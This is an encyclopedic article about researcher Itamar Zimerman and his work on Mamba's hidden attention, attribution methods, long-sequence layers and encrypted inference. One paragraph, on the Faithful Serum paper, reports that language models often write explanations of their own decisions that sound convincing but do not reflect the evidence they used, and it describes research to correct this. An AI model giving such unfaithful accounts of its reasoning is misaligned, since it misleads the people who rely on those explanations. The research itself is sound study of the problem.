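# Itamar Zimerman: research career at Tel Aviv University and IBM Research

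## Career, collaborators and the models he studies

Itamar Zimerman is a machine-learning researcher who did his doctoral research at Tel Aviv University while working as a research scientist at IBM Research. He studies neural network architectures, especially layers that process long sequences, and ways to run neural networks on encrypted data. His best-known result, with his doctoral adviser Lior Wolf and Ameen Ali, concerns Mamba, a 2023 architecture that competes with the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Mamba has no attention layer, which is central to the transformer, but the three researchers showed how to rewrite its computation as a form of attention. This makes it possible to explain Mamba's outputs with tools made for transformers.

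### Career

Zimerman describes himself on his homepage, in a copy from December 2025, as a PhD candidate in Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik School of Computer Science and an AI research scientist at IBM. The text is probably some months older than the copy, because it still lists *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) as a preprint. Ali and colleagues had presented that paper by the start of August 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing.

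The public record does not show when he joined IBM, what his thesis is about, whether he has finished it, or where he works now. The bibliography site csauthors has a category for doctoral theses, and its page *Itamar Zimerman* lists none, but the entries there stop at 2025.

Zimerman's first listed paper, written with Eliya Nachmani and Wolf, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. Zimerman and Nachmani contributed equally. The three tried to recover keys for AES, a standard cipher, from the decaying copy that remains briefly in a computer's memory after the power goes off. They combined a logic solver with neural methods from error-correcting codes.

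The computer-science bibliography dblp lists nothing by Zimerman for 2022. He began two lines of work in 2023. With Shmuel Bar-David, Nachmani and Wolf, he applied state-space layers, which carry information along a sequence in a fixed-size memory, to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. In April of that year, he and six co-authors, including Moran Baruch and Nir Drucker of IBM, posted a preprint on adapting large image-recognition networks to encrypted inputs. By November, he had written a paper with Wolf and four of the encryption researchers on a transformer that runs under homomorphic encryption, which allows additions and multiplications on data without decrypting it.

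The Mamba papers begin in March 2024 with the preprint on hidden attention. Two more appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) the following year. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2025) extended the argument to other recurrent models, and DeciMamba dealt with inputs longer than those in training. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026), another ACL paper, followed in July 2026. It expresses an entire transformer as a single attention-like operator. In a September preprint, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how many facts a Mamba model of a given size can hold in memory. Zimerman is listed last, the position that usually goes to a senior author in this field.

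csauthors lists at least 22 papers by Zimerman between 2021 and 2025, but some work appears twice, first as a preprint and then as a conference paper under a new title. ML Anthology's page *Zimerman, Itamar*, which covers a narrower set of machine-learning conferences, lists nine.

The title pages of the hidden-attention paper (in both versions), *TensorLens* and the September 2026 preprint list only Tel Aviv University. Zimerman wrote the encrypted-data papers with IBM researchers, but neither his homepage nor dblp records which affiliation he gave on them. The Tel Aviv affiliation on the 2026 papers is not evidence that he has left IBM, because he also gave only Tel Aviv on the 2025 version of the hidden-attention paper, in a year when his homepage listed both posts.

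Zimerman describes his subject as modern deep learning architectures, with an emphasis on language modelling, computer vision and "crypto applications", which in his papers means encryption. He says he is "passionate about developing architectures and understanding their design principles", and singles out transformers, state-space layers and modern recurrent networks. His homepage doesn't mention AI risk or governance, and searches under his name turned up no statement by him on either.

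### Collaborators

Wolf co-wrote all nine papers in ML Anthology's list. He took his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and the publications on his page cover brain scans, speech separation, image generation and error-correcting codes. Two 2021 papers on explaining transformers, which he wrote with Hila Chefer and Shir Gur, are the most relevant here. In one, they looked for explanations beyond pictures of the attention weights, and in the other, they extended the approach to models that combine two kinds of input, such as images and text. So when Mamba appeared, the lab already had its own attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Chefer later co-wrote a paper with Zimerman on attribution in transformers for the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

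Ali had also worked on attribution before the Mamba work. He published on it with Gur and Wolf in 2021, and in 2022 he was first author of an ICML paper on better explanations for transformers through "conservative propagation". Conservation means that the scores assigned to the inputs add up to the output they explain. He and Zimerman share first authorship of the hidden-attention paper.

Nachmani specialised in neural decoders for error-correcting codes, on which he and Wolf had published in 2020. The AES attack applies that experience to a damaged key. In 2025 he and Nadav Schneider co-authored a paper with Zimerman on a variant of Mamba, listed in the ACL Anthology's *Itamar Zimerman*.

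Assaf Ben-Kish brought the problem of long contexts to the collaboration. He is first author of DeciMamba and of a May 2025 preprint on recurrent language models that take in more than their memory can hold, and second author of the September 2026 preprint. Raja Giryes, also at Tel Aviv University, co-wrote all three papers.

Baruch and Drucker brought encryption to Zimerman's work. Baruch led the 2023 preprint on image networks, and that year Drucker and Zimerman wrote a paper by themselves on the shortcuts between a network's layers, which are awkward to run on encrypted data. Baruch and Drucker were still working with him on *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025), which covers the step at which a model picks its next word. Wolf is not a co-author on that paper or on most of the encrypted-data work.

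### Self-attention

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, units such as word pieces or image patches, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Self-attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score. A function called softmax turns token i's row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

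y_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_iL v_L, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

If a token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the output comes from the first token's value. In a language model, the weighted sum of values includes only the token itself and the ones before it. Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax.

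A real layer has several such operations, or heads, side by side. Atad and colleagues write the whole layer as

Attn(X) = Σ_h A_h X W_v,h W_o,h, with A_h = softmax(Q_h K_h^T)

Here X holds all the token vectors, one per row, and W_v,h and W_o,h are head h's learned value and output matrices. Q_h and K_h hold the head's queries and keys. A_h is the attention matrix, the table of weights. Researchers often start with it when they want to know what a transformer is doing, because each row shows how much every token's value contributed to one output.

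The table is also why transformers need so much computation. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a thousand tokens need a million scores and ten thousand need a hundred million. Leaving out later tokens halves the number but doesn't change how it grows. Generating text also takes more and more memory, a problem Koren and colleagues stress, because the model stores the keys and values of every past token.

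### State-space layers

A state-space layer never goes back to earlier tokens. It keeps a state h, a vector of fixed size, and updates it once per token:

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t
y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t and y_t is the output. The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *State-Space Models and Linear Transformers* explain that A controls how the state depends on its own past, B how it depends on the input, and C how the output depends on the state. Each step takes the same amount of computation regardless of how long the sequence already is, so total computation grows in proportion to length, while the memory needed to generate text stays constant.

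Starting from an empty state and substituting one step into the next gives, for the third token,

y_3 = C B x_3 + C A B x_2 + C A² B x_1

Every earlier token contributes to the output, with one more factor of A in its weight for each step back. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the current token has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, and a token ten steps back about 0.35.

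Since A, B and C are the same at every step, the weight on a token depends only on how far back it is. The whole computation therefore becomes a convolution, one fixed pattern of weights that slides along the sequence, and a computer can work out all positions at once during training. But the fixed weights are a serious limitation for language, because a name and a filler word at the same distance fade at the same rate, and the layer cannot keep one and drop the other.

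### What Mamba changes

Mamba's core, the selective state-space layer or S6, lets the update depend on the input. As Koren and colleagues set it out, the layer computes three things afresh from each token:

B_t = S_B x_t, C_t = S_C x_t, Δ_t = softplus(S_Δ x_t)

The S matrices are learned, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps Δ_t positive. Δ_t acts as a step size: the layer multiplies the old state by exp(Δ_t A) and adds the new input, weighted by Δ_t B_t. The matrix A is fixed after training, but how strongly it acts varies from token to token with Δ_t.

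Mamba keeps the entries of A negative, so exp(Δ_t A) lies between zero and one, and the step size Δ_t controls how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes the new token. With A = −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes almost nothing, so the layer effectively skips the token. A step size of 3 keeps about 5% and writes the new token strongly. Because the weights now differ for every input, the layer can no longer be computed as a single fixed convolution. Mamba still trains in parallel by using a scan, an algorithm that combines the steps in a tree instead of one after another.

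The full Mamba block adds a short convolution and a gate to this core. The convolution mixes each token with its immediate neighbours before the state update, and the gate multiplies the output by a second signal computed from the same input. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) observed in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* that these additions improve on earlier state-space models, but that it remained largely unclear how Mamba uses selectivity and how selectivity interacts with the other parts.

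For one task Koren and colleagues have a fairly complete answer. The task is associative recall. The model gets a list of pairs, say "Anna 6, Ben 3, Carl 7", then the query "Ben", and should return 3. They stripped Mamba down to a convolution of width two and a state that never fades, so that each step only adds to the state:

h_t = h_(t-1) + x_t B_t^T, y_t = h_t C_t

The state is now a table, and x_t is the input after the convolution, which combines each token with the one before it. When the model reaches "3", x_t therefore contains both "Ben" and "3". B_t selects the earlier token, "Ben", and the update stores the pair at the address for "Ben". When "Ben" appears again as a query, C_t selects the current token, and multiplying the table by C_t returns what is stored at that address. The other entries contribute nothing if the words' addresses are all at right angles to one another.

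Perpendicular addresses for V words require V dimensions, too many for a real vocabulary. Smaller models use addresses that are only nearly perpendicular, so each stored fact adds a little noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues proved that recall still succeeds with high probability if the state size N times the embedding size D (the length of a token's vector) is on the order of the number of facts times log V. They also proved that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state can do better than that order at a given numerical precision. Storing twice as many facts doubles the required N × D, and so does expanding the vocabulary from a thousand words to a million.

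In training, the stripped-down model learned weights with almost exactly the predicted structure, and a version without the convolution failed completely. The evidence for the full Mamba is weaker, because the proofs don't cover its gate and nonlinear functions, and its accuracy follows the predicted curve only after the researchers adjusted a constant by hand. They also reported the best of several training runs at each size, which measures how much a model can hold but not how much it will reliably learn. Still, in pretrained models of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall fell at every size as the number of facts increased, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

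## Explaining Mamba and other models through attention

In March 2024, about three months after the first Mamba paper, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's selective state-space layer (S6) implicitly uses a table of weights much like a transformer's attention matrix. The layer never builds this table when it runs, but a researcher can calculate it from the model and an input.

### Deriving the hidden attention matrix

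The derivation takes one channel at a time, that is, one of the numbers in each token's vector. Let A_t be the factor that multiplies the old state at step t, and B_t the weight on the new input, with the step size Δ_t already worked into both. The update rule is then

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t

Unrolling it from an empty state, as for an ordinary state-space layer, gives for the third token

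y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. Collecting the weights in a table α turns the whole layer into y = αx, where

α_ij = C_i (product of A_k for k = j+1 to i) B_j

for every token j up to and including i, and zero for later tokens. When j = i there is nothing to multiply, and the product counts as 1.

Suppose the state is a single number, B and C are 1 at every step, A_2 = 0.5 and A_3 = 0.9. The third row of the table is then 0.45, 0.9, 1. If the third token had produced A_3 = 0.1 instead, the row would be 0.05, 0.1, 1, and that token would have removed most of the influence of the earlier tokens. No token can do this in an ordinary state-space layer because A is the same for every input.

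Real Mamba can't set A_t and B_t separately because both depend on the step size, so a token that erases the earlier state also tends to have a large effect on the new one. Unlike softmax weights, the attention weights don't have to sum to one (the row 0.45, 0.9, 1 sums to 2.35), and B and C can make them negative.

In ordinary attention, the score for a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens. Ali and colleagues rewrote Mamba's α_ij approximately as a query from token i, a key from token j and a history term that depends on every token after j up to i. They suggested that this term might help Mamba use continuous context more efficiently than attention does, but didn't test the idea. They also noted that a tiny vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own table, while a comparable transformer has three heads.

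If every A_k equals 1, the influence of earlier tokens doesn't fade, and α_ij is just the dot product of C_i and B_j. This is linear attention, a known variant of attention without the softmax. The March preprint described S6 as a variant of causal self-attention ("causal" means that no token draws on later ones), and in the 2025 ACL version Ali and colleagues changed this to causal linear attention. By then, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, who designed Mamba, had extended the link in *Transformers are SSMs*, posted in May 2024, by describing many kinds of linear attention with one family of matrices, called semiseparable matrices.

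The ACL version keeps the preprint's theorem that one S6 channel can express every function that a single attention head can, but not the reverse. The proof of the first half covers only attention without softmax, which Ali and colleagues leave out, arguing that its purpose is to normalise values and not to add expressive power. An appendix makes the more careful claim that S6 is more expressive than linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention, which is as much as the proof supports.

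For the other half they used a counting task, in which the input is a sequence of zeros and ones and the model must output the length of the current run of ones. An S6 channel can solve it if a zero resets the state, though the proof leaves out the exponential that keeps A_t above zero in the real Mamba. A single attention head fails because its final output is the same for 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, though the correct answers are 2 and 1. But the head in the proof has no information about token order, which practical transformers usually have.

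### From weights to explanations

Each table describes one channel in one layer, so explaining the model's output requires combining thousands of them. Ali and colleagues adapted two attribution methods to do this. One of them, attention rollout, averages each layer's tables over its channels, adds the identity matrix to account for the connection that carries each token past the layer unchanged, and multiplies the results from all the layers. In an image classifier, one row of the final product scores each image patch by its influence on the token the model uses to predict the class.

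Mamba-Attribution, based on the 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, produces a separate map for each class, whereas rollout produces the same map for every class. It multiplies each layer's averaged table by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the layer's output would change the score for a given class. It then sets negative values to zero and combines the layers as rollout does.

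These maps covered only the S6 core. Zimerman and colleagues extended them to the rest of the Mamba block by writing each part as a matrix. The gate multiplies each position's output by a number, so it is a diagonal matrix W. The short convolution is a matrix M that repeats the same few weights along its diagonals. The activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so once the input is known it is also a diagonal matrix, Z. The block becomes

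y = W α Z M x

and the product W α Z M is again a table of tokens by tokens. The formula leaves out the linear projections at either end, since these work within a token and don't move information between tokens.

The same steps work for other gated linear RNNs. At each token, Griffin's recurrent block keeps a fraction a_t of its old state and gives the new input a weight proportional to √(1 − a_t²), so it adds less of the new input when it keeps more of the old state. RWKV is closer to softmax attention. To weight an earlier token, it subtracts a distance penalty from that token's key, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of all such terms, so the weights are positive and sum to one before the gate is applied. Zimerman and colleagues simplified RWKV slightly by ignoring a step that blends each token's value with the previous token's.

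### How well the maps score

A perturbation test checks whether the high-scoring parts of an input affect the model's predictions. The researchers black out pixels in order of their scores, from 10% to 90% of the image, and measure the area under the accuracy curve. Accuracy should collapse if they remove the most relevant pixels first, giving a small area, and hold up if they remove the least relevant first. A segmentation test compares the map of scores with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Its main measure, mIoU, is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over foreground and background.

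Zimerman and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, using the class-specific method in each case:

| Test | S6-only maps | Full-block maps | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation overlap, mIoU (higher is better) | 54.24 | 62.51 | 60.63 |
| Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | 16.62 | 11.35 | 15.35 |
| Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) | 39.63 | 51.31 | 48.09 |

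They also tested the full-block formula with parts removed. With S6 alone, mIoU fell to 53.19, close to the earlier method's score. Removing only the gate gave 55.78, and removing only the convolution gave 50.64, which is surprisingly lower than the score for S6 alone. Removing the activation had little effect, with mIoU at 62.41.

The scores in the table compare explanation methods on one model, and Ali and colleagues warn that they do not show Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer. One reason is that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its area in both perturbation tests regardless of the map's quality. The useful comparison is between the S6-only and full-block columns, which concern the same model and show a large improvement.

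The improvement is smaller for language. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the researchers added words to a blank input in order of relevance and tracked the model's output. For a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 with the full-block maps. When they removed the least relevant words first, the error in the output fell from 1.765 to 1.588. Both changes are improvements, although the table caption in Zimerman and colleagues reverses the direction of improvement for the two measures. In similar tests on film reviews, RWKV's maps did about as well as those for Mamba and BERT, an older transformer. For Griffin, the paper shows pictures of the attention tables but no such test.

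The team also tried using the maps to improve a model's answers with AMPLIFY, an existing method that builds prompts from explanations. On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 44.54% with an ordinary prompt, 53.11% with S6-only maps and 56.15% with full-block maps. Across the three tasks and two model sizes in the table, full-block maps raised scores by an average of about 6 points over the ordinary prompt (the paper's text gives 9.8%). This was only 1.2 points more than S6-only maps, and for the larger model the two kinds of map gave almost the same scores on two of the three tasks.

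### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and researchers have raised the title's objection to attention maps ever since. A weight in the table shows how much of token j's vector goes into token i's output at one layer, but not whether the model's answer depended on token j. By the later layers, the vector at position j contains information from many other tokens, and the weight doesn't reflect how large the vector is or what the rest of the network does with it.

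Both Mamba papers cite the objection and reply briefly that researchers rely on attention matrices to explain transformers anyway. This appeal to common practice does not answer the objection. The perturbation tests are a better answer, since they compare the maps with what the model does. The derivation is also limited because the table is exact for one input, and changing a token changes the table. The table shows how the layer mixed the tokens given its values of A, B and C, but not which tokens were responsible for those values.

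The strongest competing method was *MambaLRP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024). Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller and Oliver Eberle, three of the four researchers, had worked with Ali and Wolf on the 2022 paper about conservative propagation. The four consider attention-based explanations often unreliable and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP starts with the model's output score and passes it back layer by layer to the input, keeping the total constant. They found that a basic version of LRP fails to keep the total constant in Mamba's activation, S6 layer and gate. The gate, for example, multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, so the basic version counts the relevance twice. They corrected this by treating half of the output as a constant.

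Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then removed input features in both orders and scored each method by the difference between the two areas, where higher is better. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.715, against 2.676 for Mamba-Attribution and 2.427 for rollout. It also scored highest on all four text datasets. This is good evidence that the S6-only maps miss a lot of what drives Mamba's output. They didn't test the full-block maps, so it is unclear how much of the gap those maps close.

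The two approaches are more alike than the dispute suggests, because both treat A_t, B_t and C_t as constants for a given input. MambaLRP does this to fix the S6 layer, and the same step makes the hidden attention table possible. Without this rule, MambaLRP's ImageNet score dropped to 0.144.

Ali and colleagues responded in the ACL version with a segmentation test that reversed the order, with Mamba-Attribution scoring 54.24 mIoU and the LRP-based method 49.98. Both results can be right, because a perturbation test measures how well a map finds what the model relies on, while a segmentation test measures how well it covers the object. MambaLRP's maps picked out an elephant's tusks in one photograph and, in another, a watermark that had influenced the prediction. Such maps are useful for finding faults in a model but will overlap poorly with an outline of the object. The perturbation result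 should count for more in judging whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 1,024 channels, too many to inspect a separate table for each channel. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead splits each layer's output vector into one contribution per input token, including the effects of the convolution, gate and output projection, and uses the size of each contribution as its score. The method approximates the activation, which doesn't split exactly into a sum.

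Pitorro and Treviso tested this on a task with a known answer, in which a small model repeats a string of 50 tokens and each copied token should depend on its original. For Mamba-2, average precision (how well the scores single out the correct pairs) rose from 0.49 with the S6-only maps to 0.86. In German-to-English translation with the smallest Mamba, the error in matching words to their translations, measured against human alignments, fell from 0.84 to 0.46. MambaLRP scored 0.50, but it combines all layers into one map, while the other two figures come from whichever layer did best. They also retrained a model without the activation, which made the decomposition exact and left translation quality almost unchanged.

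In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero across nine consecutive layers at a time and observed how the model's behavior changed. For Mamba-2, they relied on Dao and Gu's proof that one class of state-space models is equivalent to a subclass of linear-attention transformers. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models under comparison completed correctly.

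Cutting the link from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers markedly lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. Of the three, only GPT-2 depended heavily on the first token of the prompt. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, which the team could not explain. Almost all of the effect of cutting the subject's link came from the one-third of channels whose memory fades most slowly.

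These experiments answer part of the 2019 objection by showing that some entries in the table affect the model's predictions. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show what information passes along a link, or what the gate and convolution contribute.

### What the teams say explanation is for

Ali and colleagues write that the lack of such tools makes Mamba harder to debug and may limit its use in "socially sensitive domains" that require explanations. Zimerman and colleagues hope their methods will help people understand and manage "robustness, bias, fairness, and safety". Both papers present these concerns as motives, and neither includes an experiment on fairness or safety.

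Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a small experiment on bias. They trained Mamba models to identify medical occupations from short biographies and looked at the five most relevant tokens in each case. With the smallest model, about 6% of these tokens for nurses were gendered words, all of them female, compared with about 1% for surgeons.

### Later work on transformers

In his later papers on explanation, Zimerman returned to the transformer. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), he, Yarden Bakish, Chefer and Wolf argued that the transformer versions of relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes MambaLRP, lacked a way to attribute relevance to position.

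In TensorLens, Atad and colleagues extended the approach of the Mamba papers to every part of a transformer. Attention moves information between tokens, but the feed-forward layers mix the channels within each token, so a token-by-token table can't represent both. They used a four-way table that records how each channel of each input token affects each channel of each output token. As with Mamba's activation, they fix the nonlinear parts at their values for the given input. The table can be collapsed into an ordinary attention-like matrix.

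The perturbation tests masked up to 30% of the tokens, most relevant first, and measured how far the model's final representation moved. On the image model DeiT-Base, the best version of TensorLens scored above 0.82, while all eight older ways of combining attention matrices scored below 0.6. On BERT, it scored above 0.158 and the others scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that generate text, where TensorLens came first or second. The method also requires a lot of computation. For a 128-token input to BERT-Base, the full table has nearly ten billion entries. The team tested only small models, the largest with roughly a billion parameters.

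In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) studied the explanations that language models write about their own decisions. These can sound convincing without reflecting the evidence that the model used. The researchers tested the explanations with counterfactuals, which examine how a decision changes under altered conditions, and found that they were often unfaithful. To improve them without retraining the model, they used an attribution method to score the input tokens by their influence on the decision. The scores then guide changes to the model's attention while it writes the explanation. They report significantly more faithful explanations across several models, benchmarks and prompts. The approach depends on accurate attribution scores, since wrong scores would steer the explanation towards the wrong evidence.

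## Layers for long sequences

Most of Zimerman's architecture papers are about what a layer needs to use information from far back in a sequence, whether the layer accesses earlier tokens directly, as attention does, or only through a fixed-size state.

The early papers applied layers designed for long inputs to new areas. Decision S4 (ICLR 2023) used state-space layers for reinforcement learning, and Zimerman reports that they handled long-range dependencies better than transformers and ran more efficiently. In *Focus Your Attention* (EMNLP 2023), he, Shahar Lutati and Wolf built a language model on adaptive IIR filters, which compute each output partly from their own earlier outputs. They showed that second-order filters, which look back two outputs, can express more than state-space models while remaining stable. Two 2024 papers dealt with images, where a patch has neighbours above, below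 and on either side. A two-dimensional state-space layer, designed with Ethan Baron and Wolf, improved several vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. Hyena N-D, designed with Wolf, extended the long-convolution layer Hyena to several dimensions, and a vision transformer that used it in place of attention was efficient in its use of data and memory.

### Locality and smoothness

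By 2023, state-space layers scored far higher than transformers on Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Zimerman and Wolf investigated why in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers* (2024). They posted a first version in 2023 as *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*.

They argued that transformers have enough expressive power. A single attention layer with N heads can reproduce any state-space layer with N channels, and large transformers reached nearly 100% when the training data included the validation set. Training difficulties also seemed an unlikely cause, since attention connects a distant token as directly as a near one. They concluded that transformers probably overfit, learning patterns from the training examples that don't hold for new ones. They also cited a 2023 result by Amos, Berant and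 Gupta, who closed the gap between transformers and state-space layers by pretraining the transformers. That result fits the overfitting explanation well, because the architecture stayed the same.

Zimerman and Wolf then compared the convolution patterns inside several successful layers and found two shared properties. The weights shrink exponentially with distance (locality), and neighbouring weights are similar (smoothness). They attribute success on long-range tasks partly to locality, reasoning that each layer combines nearby tokens and the next layer combines the results, so information travels a long way in stages.

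They built both properties into attention and called the result LaS, for "local and smooth":

weights = AP(softmax(exp(−αD) ⊙ QKᵀ/√d))

D holds the distance between each pair of tokens, d is the length of a key, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. AP replaces each weight with an average over its neighbours in the row. Each head has its own fixed α, so some heads attend further back than others, and the change adds no learned parameters. With α = 0.1, the score of a token ten steps back shrinks to 37% of its value. Distant tokens still get some weight, because softmax gives even a score of zero a positive weight, but it is hard for a head to give one of them much more weight than the rest.

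| Task (accuracy, %) | Transformer | LaS attention | S4, first version | S4, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps (nested list operations) | 36.37 | 53.05 | 58.35 | 59.60 |
| Text | 64.27 | 79.28 | 76.02 | 86.82 |
| Retrieval (matching documents) | 57.46 | 85.56 | 87.09 | 90.90 |
| Image (pixels in a line) | 42.44 | 70.44 | 87.26 | 88.65 |
| Pathfinder (tracing a path) | 71.40 | 81.62 | 86.05 | 94.20 |
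| Average of these five | 54.39 | 73.99 | 78.95 | 84.03 |

S4 is a state-space layer that predates Mamba. Its published averages, 80.48 and 86.09, are higher than those in the table because they include a sixth task, Path-X, for which Zimerman and Wolf give no LaS score. LaS gains less over a second transformer baseline in their comparison, which averaged 59.24. The fairest comparison for LaS is with the first version of S4, because both read the sequence in one direction only. The remaining gap between them is five points.

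Decay and smoothing both helped. In a version that needs less computation because it attends only within blocks of 128 tokens, decay alone averaged 63.16 on four tasks, smoothing alone 66.00, and the two together 68.52. ALiBi, an existing method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, scored 56.47.

There is reason to doubt how well the Long Range Arena benchmark tests long-range ability. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) reports that small convolutions with a bounded range come close to the best scores. In one setting, they scored 89.04% on Retrieval, against 91.25% for the leading model, MEGA, but only 72.28% on Pathfinder, against MEGA's 96.01%. If most of the tasks reward attention to nearby tokens, a layer biased towards those tokens will do well whether or not it can use distant ones.

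Zimerman and Wolf found the weakness themselves on a synthetic task that requires picking one element out of a sequence, where LaS scored 0.783 and ordinary attention 0.971 (1 is perfect). LaS slightly improved language modelling on two small datasets but slightly worsened it with a larger model and dataset. It looks like a useful bias when data is scarce, not a general way to use distant information.

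### How far back Mamba reaches

Mamba's state can in principle carry information over any distance. In *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers* (2025), Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues proved that one channel of a simplified S6 layer can compute polynomials whose degree grows with the length of the input, while linear attention needs a number of layers that grows logarithmically with the length to do the same. They also proved that four Mamba layers with enough channels can express any polynomial up to a given degree, and derived a bound on S6's generalisation error that doesn't grow with length.

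Trained models fall well short of this. In *DeciMamba* (2024), Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba model on 2,000-token inputs, then ran it on 16,000-token inputs. In layer 17, the hidden attention matrix was dense for the short input, but for the long one its entries faded out towards the lower rows, so the last tokens received almost no information from the first.

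To measure the effect, they took the last token's row of the matrix and calculated the average distance it looks back, weighted by the size of each entry:

mean distance = Σ_j (L − j) |α_Lj| / Σ_j |α_Lj|

For a row of 0.45, 0.9 and 1, this gives (2 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.9) / 2.35, or about 0.77 tokens. The team trained language models with 80 million parameters at several context lengths. Models trained on longer inputs looked further back. Each model also looked further back on longer test inputs, but this distance grew more slowly than the input, so the model used a smaller share of it.

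The cause is the product of decay factors between the first token and the last, which equals exp(A(Δ_2 + … + Δ_L)). If A is −1 and the average step size is 0.001, the first token keeps about 14% of its strength after 2,000 tokens but only about a ten-millionth after 16,000. A layer learns decay rates that suit its training length, and nothing in training favors slower ones. In most layers the sum of step sizes grew in proportion to length, which the team regards as intentional because those layers process local patterns. The sum grew much faster in layers 16 and 17, which mattered most for the long-range task.

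DeciMamba leaves the decay alone and shortens the sequence. A token with a small step size barely changes the state, so dropping it should lose little. At each selected layer the method averages every token's step size over the channels and keeps only the P_s tokens with the largest values:

P_s = L_base × β^s, for s = 0, 1, 2, …

For one task, the team set L_base to 2,000 and β to 0.5 and applied the rule from layer 13 to layer 21. The first of these layers passes on at most 2,000 tokens, the next 1,000, then 500, with a minimum of 20. Fixing the number of tokens kept at each layer means that each layer processes roughly the same length as in training. When they instead kept half of the tokens at every layer, the model handled 32,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 under the original rule.

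The team drops tokens in the layers with the largest mean distance, since these layers already handle long-range links. Dropping tokens from layer 8 onwards made the model fail completely, probably because the early layers do not yet identify which tokens are important.

The claim of extrapolation to 25 times the training length comes from a document-retrieval task. The model gets a question and a set of short passages, and must return the number of the passage that contains the answer. The team trained on 11 passages, about 2,000 tokens, and tested on up to 300 passages. Ordinary Mamba's performance declined sharply beyond 40 passages, while the team reports that DeciMamba kept working up to about 250, or 50,000 tokens. The set-up made the task easier because the question appeared again before every passage, so the model could assess each one as it processed it.

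DeciMamba improves on Mamba at moderate lengths, but it is not reliable at 25 times its training length. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on the same task for DeciMamba with 130 million parameters. The model found the right passage among 60 passages 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.3% for Mamba, but its accuracy fell to 5.3% with 160 passages.

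Another test, passkey retrieval, requires a model to find a five-digit code hidden in ordinary text. DeciMamba extended the workable length in this test from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. On PG-19, a collection of books, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Mamba's perplexity stayed low up to about five times its training length, and DeciMamba's up to about 20 times. On the longest inputs, even dropping tokens at random gave lower perplexity than processing all of them.

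### Which tokens to keep

In *LAMB*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers did not understand why dropping tokens works or where it fails. They studied the question with the hidden attention matrix from Ali and colleagues, and so used Zimerman's work on explanation to criticise his work on long inputs. In a channel with long memory, about 20% of the tokens received 80% of the attention from the text the model later generated, so a model can drop most tokens and still keep most of the attention pattern.

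It is hard to pick the right 20% of tokens in advance. DeciMamba and LongMamba, an earlier method by Ye and others, both choose tokens by step size. But the step size mainly shows how strongly the layer writes a token into the state, and a token's influence also depends on whether later tokens read it out. LAMB instead scores each token by the attention it receives from the last 32 tokens of the prompt. When 20% of the tokens were kept, this preserved about four times as much of the later attention as the step-size rule.

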